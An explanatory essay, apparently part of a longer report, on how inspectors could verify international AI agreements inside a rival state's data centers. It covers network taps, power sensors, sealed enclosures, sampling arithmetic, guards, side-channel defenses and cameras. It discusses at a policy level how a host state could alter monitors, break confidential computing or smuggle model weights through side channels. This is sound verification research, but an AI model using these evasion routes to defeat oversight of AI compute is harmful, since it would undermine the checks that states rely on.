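There may be thousands of identical monitors, too many to examine at each visit. The two sides also can't lock the room so that neither enters alone, as they did with stored treaty equipment, because the host's technicians have to keep the data center running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 AI chips would replace about 45 a year, or one every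 eight days. This count excludes repairs to fans, cables and power supplies, and any of this work could put a technician with tools next to a monitor.

Researchers have proposed several kinds of equipment that would stay in the data center. Network taps copy the traffic on a cable, either between servers or where the data center connects to the outside world. Analog sensors measure quantities such as power draw and temperature, from which inspectors can estimate how hard the chips are working. Cameras watch the racks and the monitoring equipment. Secure enclosures hold an AI chip or a whole server, together with electronics that check what it does.

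### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors would need fewer separate monitors if AI chips kept trustworthy records of their own work. Many recent processors offer confidential computing, which isolates running code and data from the rest of the machine and produces a signed statement of which code is running. An inspector could check this statement, called an attestation, from abroad. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors, features inside the chip would give the clearest view of what it computes, because any external device has to infer this.

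But the host owns the chip and can tamper with the machine around it. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and a modest budget could defeat confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors. One group worked at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, the other mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The American group also found that the weakness undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips, because that protection depends partly on the processor beside them.

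Intel and AMD replied that these features are not meant to resist attacks by someone with physical access. That is a reasonable answer for companies that rent cloud servers, because they mostly worry about other customers and malicious software and trust the provider to guard the building. In an agreement between rival states, however, the provider is the adversary, so inspectors would be using the features for a purpose they were not designed for.

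Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Some products have improved with sustained effort. Bypassing the iPhone's startup protection was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years. However, manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a strong reason to put the monitoring in separate devices, which engineers can design for security and add to chips that are already installed.

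### Monitors that both sides have checked

A separate monitor has to satisfy the host as well as the inspectors. Baker and colleagues would have both sides agree on one design, as simple as possible, and publish it. Each side would then take its own precautions:

- The host would scan the devices for additions, take a random sample apart more thoroughly, and watch the manufacturing and assembly. It would also limit how much data each monitor could send and what the data could contain.
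- The inspectors would buy from suppliers they trust, vet the design and the finished devices themselves, and put the monitors in tamper-evident enclosures. They would routinely inspect a random sample of those enclosures.

This resembles the Los Alamos scheme, in which both sides examine identical copies. But the Los Alamos inspectors needed their chosen machine to stay unaltered only until a measurement. A monitor has to stay unaltered for years, so its inspectors have to keep sampling for as long as the agreement lasts.

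The monitor's chips are the hardest part to vet. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under a microscope and compare the result with the agreed design. This destroys the chip, and advanced chips have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by dividing it among several copies of the chip and scanning only the parts that matter for security. Cankaya is more pessimistic in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Researchers have demonstrated alterations made during manufacture that leave a chip's layout unchanged and are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Scanning therefore can't prove that a chip is unaltered, but it is still worthwhile because it rules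 out cruder alterations.

Data speed also affects a monitor's design. Traffic between servers can reach about 100 gigabytes a second on one link, which would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so a tap can keep only a random sample. Traffic between individual chips is about ten times faster, and tapping it would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Precise results may require one device for every AI chip, which could mean millions of monitors. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper, but the host could hide more work within the margin of error.

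Baker and colleagues supplement the monitors with other evidence. Their six layers are features inside the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself if states build it fully, and they expect the layers that depend on people to help protect the others. To alter many monitors, a host would need people to find a weakness, make the parts and install them, and any of those people might talk. The host could reduce this risk by using a small, carefully chosen team, and there will be fewer potential witnesses if AI systems take over more of the work.

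The technical layers are also less independent than they look. If the taps and the power sensors sit in the same type of enclosure, a host that learns to open it without leaving a trace has defeated both layers. Evidence from people fails for different reasons, so it probably adds more than another sensor would. It is also the closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues think a host could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them.

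### How many of 10,000 devices to examine

Suppose a host has 10,000 monitors and the inspectors want a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered monitor in their sample. The sampling formula used earlier for 100 devices gives these results:

| Monitors the host has altered | Monitors to examine |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

If the host has altered only one monitor, the inspectors' chance of finding it equals the share of monitors they examine, so they must examine 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance. When the host alters a fixed share of the monitors, the size of the installation matters little. If a host altered 1 percent of a million monitors, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered monitor by examining about 299. The host can lower its risk of detection by altering a smaller share, or only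 a few.

Engineers should therefore try to prevent anyone from cheating by altering only a few devices. Baker and colleagues focus on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. If each monitor watches a few dozen chips and reports separately, a host hiding work on that scale might have to alter a hundred monitors or more. If all the monitors send their reports through one computer, the host might need to alter only that computer, and a random sample of 294 devices would have less than a 3 percent chance of including it. Inspectors should keep such a computer outside the host's control or have someone watch it all the time.

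For the same reason, each monitor needs its own signing key. Overlapping monitors would also help. If a cable had a tap at each end, the host would have to alter both taps in ways that agreed.

Some violations are too small for sampling to work. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is a host running an approved AI model for a forbidden purpose. One server might be enough for that, and altering one or two monitors might hide it. Sampling can give good assurance against a large secret training run but almost none against a small secret use of an approved model, so a government should know which of these worries it before paying for protection against either.

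If the laboratory recognised only half of the altered monitors it examined, the inspectors would need a sample of about 590 instead of 294. Taking 294 every three months would use up 1,176 a year, or about 12 percent of the monitors installed.

Tearing down monitors to inspect them is affordable only if each one is cheap. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) puts the cost of a rack of AI servers at about $4 million, so tearing down 294 racks would cost almost $1.2 billion. Tearing down ten would cost $40 million but have less than a 10 percent chance of catching a host that had altered one rack in a hundred.

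### Sealing the monitor in with the chip

A host could leave a tap untouched and route traffic around it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) aims to prevent this by keeping the AI chip and its monitor together in a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The monitor, called a "guarantee processor", checks what the chip is doing against agreed rules, ideally from the only path by which data enter and leave. It can treat the AI chip as a black box, so the inspectors don't have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

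According to Petrie and Aarne, inspectors who only want to know whether the host has kept to the rules so far need an enclosure that shows tampering. If they want a guarantee about the future, the enclosure must also disable the chip when someone breaks in, because a state that had decided to leave the agreement openly would not care about leaving evidence of tampering.

They concede that a state can probably defeat the best enclosures available today and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. But they argue that tamper evidence is still useful across many devices, because a state that might open one enclosure without leaving a trace would find it much harder to do so thousands of times. With a hypothetical 99 percent chance of success each time, a host would have about a 37 percent chance of opening 100 enclosures unnoticed and almost no chance of opening 1,000.

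This works only if the inspectors look at all or nearly all the enclosures. One marked enclosure among 10,000 would probably escape a sample of 294. Inspectors therefore need both a quick check of every enclosure, to find any that were opened clumsily, and a laboratory examination of a few, to find alterations inside enclosures that look untouched. MIRI expects that inspectors could superficially check most of a data center's equipment.

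An AI chip is also much harder to seal than a stored detector. It can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall. IBM and Private Machines sell sealed security modules with the highest rating under the relevant US standard. Researchers broke an older IBM model, but nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Engineers would have to adapt this protection to a larger and much hotter device.

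A container around a whole rack is quicker to design than one that fits closely around a chip, and Petrie and Aarne note that the enclosure could even be the entire data center. But a large enclosure gives an intruder access to many chips at once and needs opening more often. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a rack of 72 chips would need a chip replaced about every three years, and a data center with 10,000 chips would still have to open an enclosure about 45 times a year. Each repair would be an opportunity to disguise tampering as maintenance.

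Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare chips inside the enclosure so that it can stay closed after a few failures. This seems the most promising solution, because otherwise an inspector would have to attend a repair almost every week. It suits some network layouts better than others, though, since in certain designs a single failed chip disrupts its neighbours' traffic.

### Guarding the building

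Cankaya assumes the opposite, that nobody will soon be able to make hardware reveal all tampering by a highly capable state. The design therefore requires access control, guarding and inspection. Seals and signing keys may help, but inspectors never rely on them alone. The design sorts everything in the data center by how much the inspectors and the host can trust it.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
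|---|---|
| Watched continuously | People entering and leaving, and the devices they touch; the cabling of taps and sensors; radio and sound signals from the servers; the outer perimeter |
| Inspected at random | Simple optical parts that contain no logic; the sensors that listen for hidden signals; evidence of who made each device; any seals |
| Never trusted, even after inspection | Processors made by anyone except the side relying on them; software that this side neither wrote nor can prove correct mathematically |

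The third row removes the need for a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses its own processors, and the two compare results. The process has six steps:

1. A tap on the link between a group of servers and the outside computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. An optical splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The host computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
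3. The host stores the full traffic, which stays in its building.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers on the site.
5. At least three systems there, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, re-run the recorded AI work and check it against the rules.
6. The systems release a result only if they agree.

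An altered tap is much less useful to the host under this arrangement. If the host makes a tap report harmless traffic while the servers do something forbidden, the false traffic has to match the stored data, and the inspectors' own computers have to reproduce it when they re-run the work. Cankaya would also build each tap with several processors, made by different suppliers, that check one another's hashes, so the host would have to alter all of them consistently. To catch a host that invents a plausible workload and runs something else, the inspectors would compare the recorded work with how much the servers could have done in the time.

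Random sampling also works better on records than on devices, because inspectors can examine a record without destroying anything. Checking about 3,000 records would give them a 95 percent chance of catching a host that had falsified one record in 1,000. The host has to keep the records for as long as the inspectors may ask for them, and it fails the check if it can't produce one.

The weak point is the building itself, because the design works only if the taps are on the right cables and stay there. Cankaya leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how a tap could raise an alarm that the host can't block. The draft acknowledges that a complete design would have to protect every stage of a device's life but doesn't attempt this, which leaves the gap in custody between the factory and the rack unsolved.

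A state could try to recruit the guards, so Cankaya suggests teams with mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another. Rival states accepted a permanent foreign presence at START's continuous monitoring posts, but only at the perimeter and gates. Foreign guards inside a data center would also see who touches which server.

Like a scratched seal, a mismatched hash is ambiguous, because tampering, a software fault or a random memory error could cause it. Cankaya proposes a trial period to learn which errors are normal, followed by steps agreed in advance for investigating the rest, but does not specify the steps.

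Despite these gaps, making guards a prerequisite seems the right choice. The record of ordinary seals gives little reason to depend on them against a state, and physical access defeated confidential computing. Guards are also available early. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that increased access, such as physical inspections of data centers, could often substitute for technical methods that would need years of research. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras almost immediately if governments let them in, so the main obstacle would be political consent.

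### Traffic that avoids the taps

Even a perfect tap captures only what passes through its cable. A host might hide a transmitter in a server and send data by radio, through the power lines, or as sound through the cooling pipes. MIRI surveyed these unofficial routes, called side channels, and asked whether inspectors could make them useless at a reasonable cost.

The study allows a leak of a few kilobits a second, which makes the defenses much cheaper than blocking every signal would. Smuggled data would typically be stolen weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. At 5 kilobits a second, moving the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. That rate would also be too slow for most methods of training a model across distant chips.

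Metal enclosures and filters weaken any hidden signal, and jammers add background noise that makes it harder to receive. Sensors monitor for unauthorized transmissions, and inspectors make unannounced visits to search for hidden equipment. These defenses reinforce one another. For example, a host that increases its transmitter's power to overcome the jamming is easier for the sensors to detect.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between about $35,000 and $150,000 for every eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes the cost of guards and of any servers that inspectors take apart. It comes from a three-week study, and the price of the power filters, an important component, was hard to establish because manufacturers currently make them in small numbers. Before trusting the design, the parties would still need to build a prototype and hire a group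 of attackers, known as a red team, to try to get past it.

The enclosures, jammers and sensors would also stay in the host's building for years, which adds to the number of devices at risk. Inspectors would have to authenticate and recheck them, just like the taps. However, an altered jammer is harder for the host to exploit than an altered tap, because to open a channel the host would also need a hidden transmitter and a way to get its signal past the sensors.

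### Cameras and staged inspections

Several of these designs use cameras to protect other equipment, so they need cameras that a host can't fool. The IAEA has cameras built for this purpose, but Avellar and Grunewald found that they are not commercially available. As part of a study of how the US government could check that exported AI chips stay where they should, they looked for a substitute among ordinary security cameras. One model had hardware for storing keys and digital certificates, but they could not confirm whether it attached the time and location to its footage.

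An ordinary camera with a certificate can show which device recorded a picture. However, it may lack the IAEA camera's sealed core and tamper detection, so a host left alone with it may be able to interfere with what it records. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of at least one other, as Skogmo did with TRACE in the 1980s. They also warn that software could replace a live picture with an AI-generated one, and suggest that inspectors make unpredictable requests during a video inspection, such as asking staff to hold up a code.

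In-person visits are harder to fake, but they can still be faked. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators replaced machines they had already shipped with non-working replicas that carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations about people who worked for a company, not a state, but they suggest that inspectors should confirm that a monitor is running and answering with its own key before they accept that it is the one they installed.

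Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the US government name chips by serial number and require their owners to send them to a nearby embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This would show that a chip was probably still in the country, but it would be a poor way to check a monitor for tampering, because the host would have unsupervised access to the device for a day or more.

### What existed by December 2026

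No state appears to have installed any of these monitors in another state's data center, and no complete design seems to have been through a public red-team test. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of the chip enclosure and its processor in less than two years if the work were funded. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne proposed a project to build a tamper-evident enclosure and have outsiders attack it. They estimated the work at 2 to 10 person-years and wanted results that data centers could use within one to three years.

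Several components do exist:

- Ordinary network taps are commercial products. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network, although there the owner of the network wanted the recording.
- Researchers at Rice University built a network switch that removes hidden signals from traffic. It was reprogrammable, and a treaty would probably need a version with its functions fixed in hardware, which nobody had made when Cankaya wrote the draft.
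- Amodo Design, an engineering company, has published early work on tapping data-center networks and on proving that a machine's memory has been wiped.
- Developers have demonstrated a basic method for estimating where an Nvidia H100 chip is from how quickly it answers a signal, and Nvidia is developing its own version. This can show where a chip is but not what it is computing.

None of this work tests whether a monitor can survive years in a building run by a state that wants to defeat it. Governments may have done such tests in secret, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects with more advanced protection than anything on sale. An inspecting state could use such classified work in its own monitors, but the host would want to examine the design before allowing the device into its data center, and the inspecting state would be reluctant to show it.
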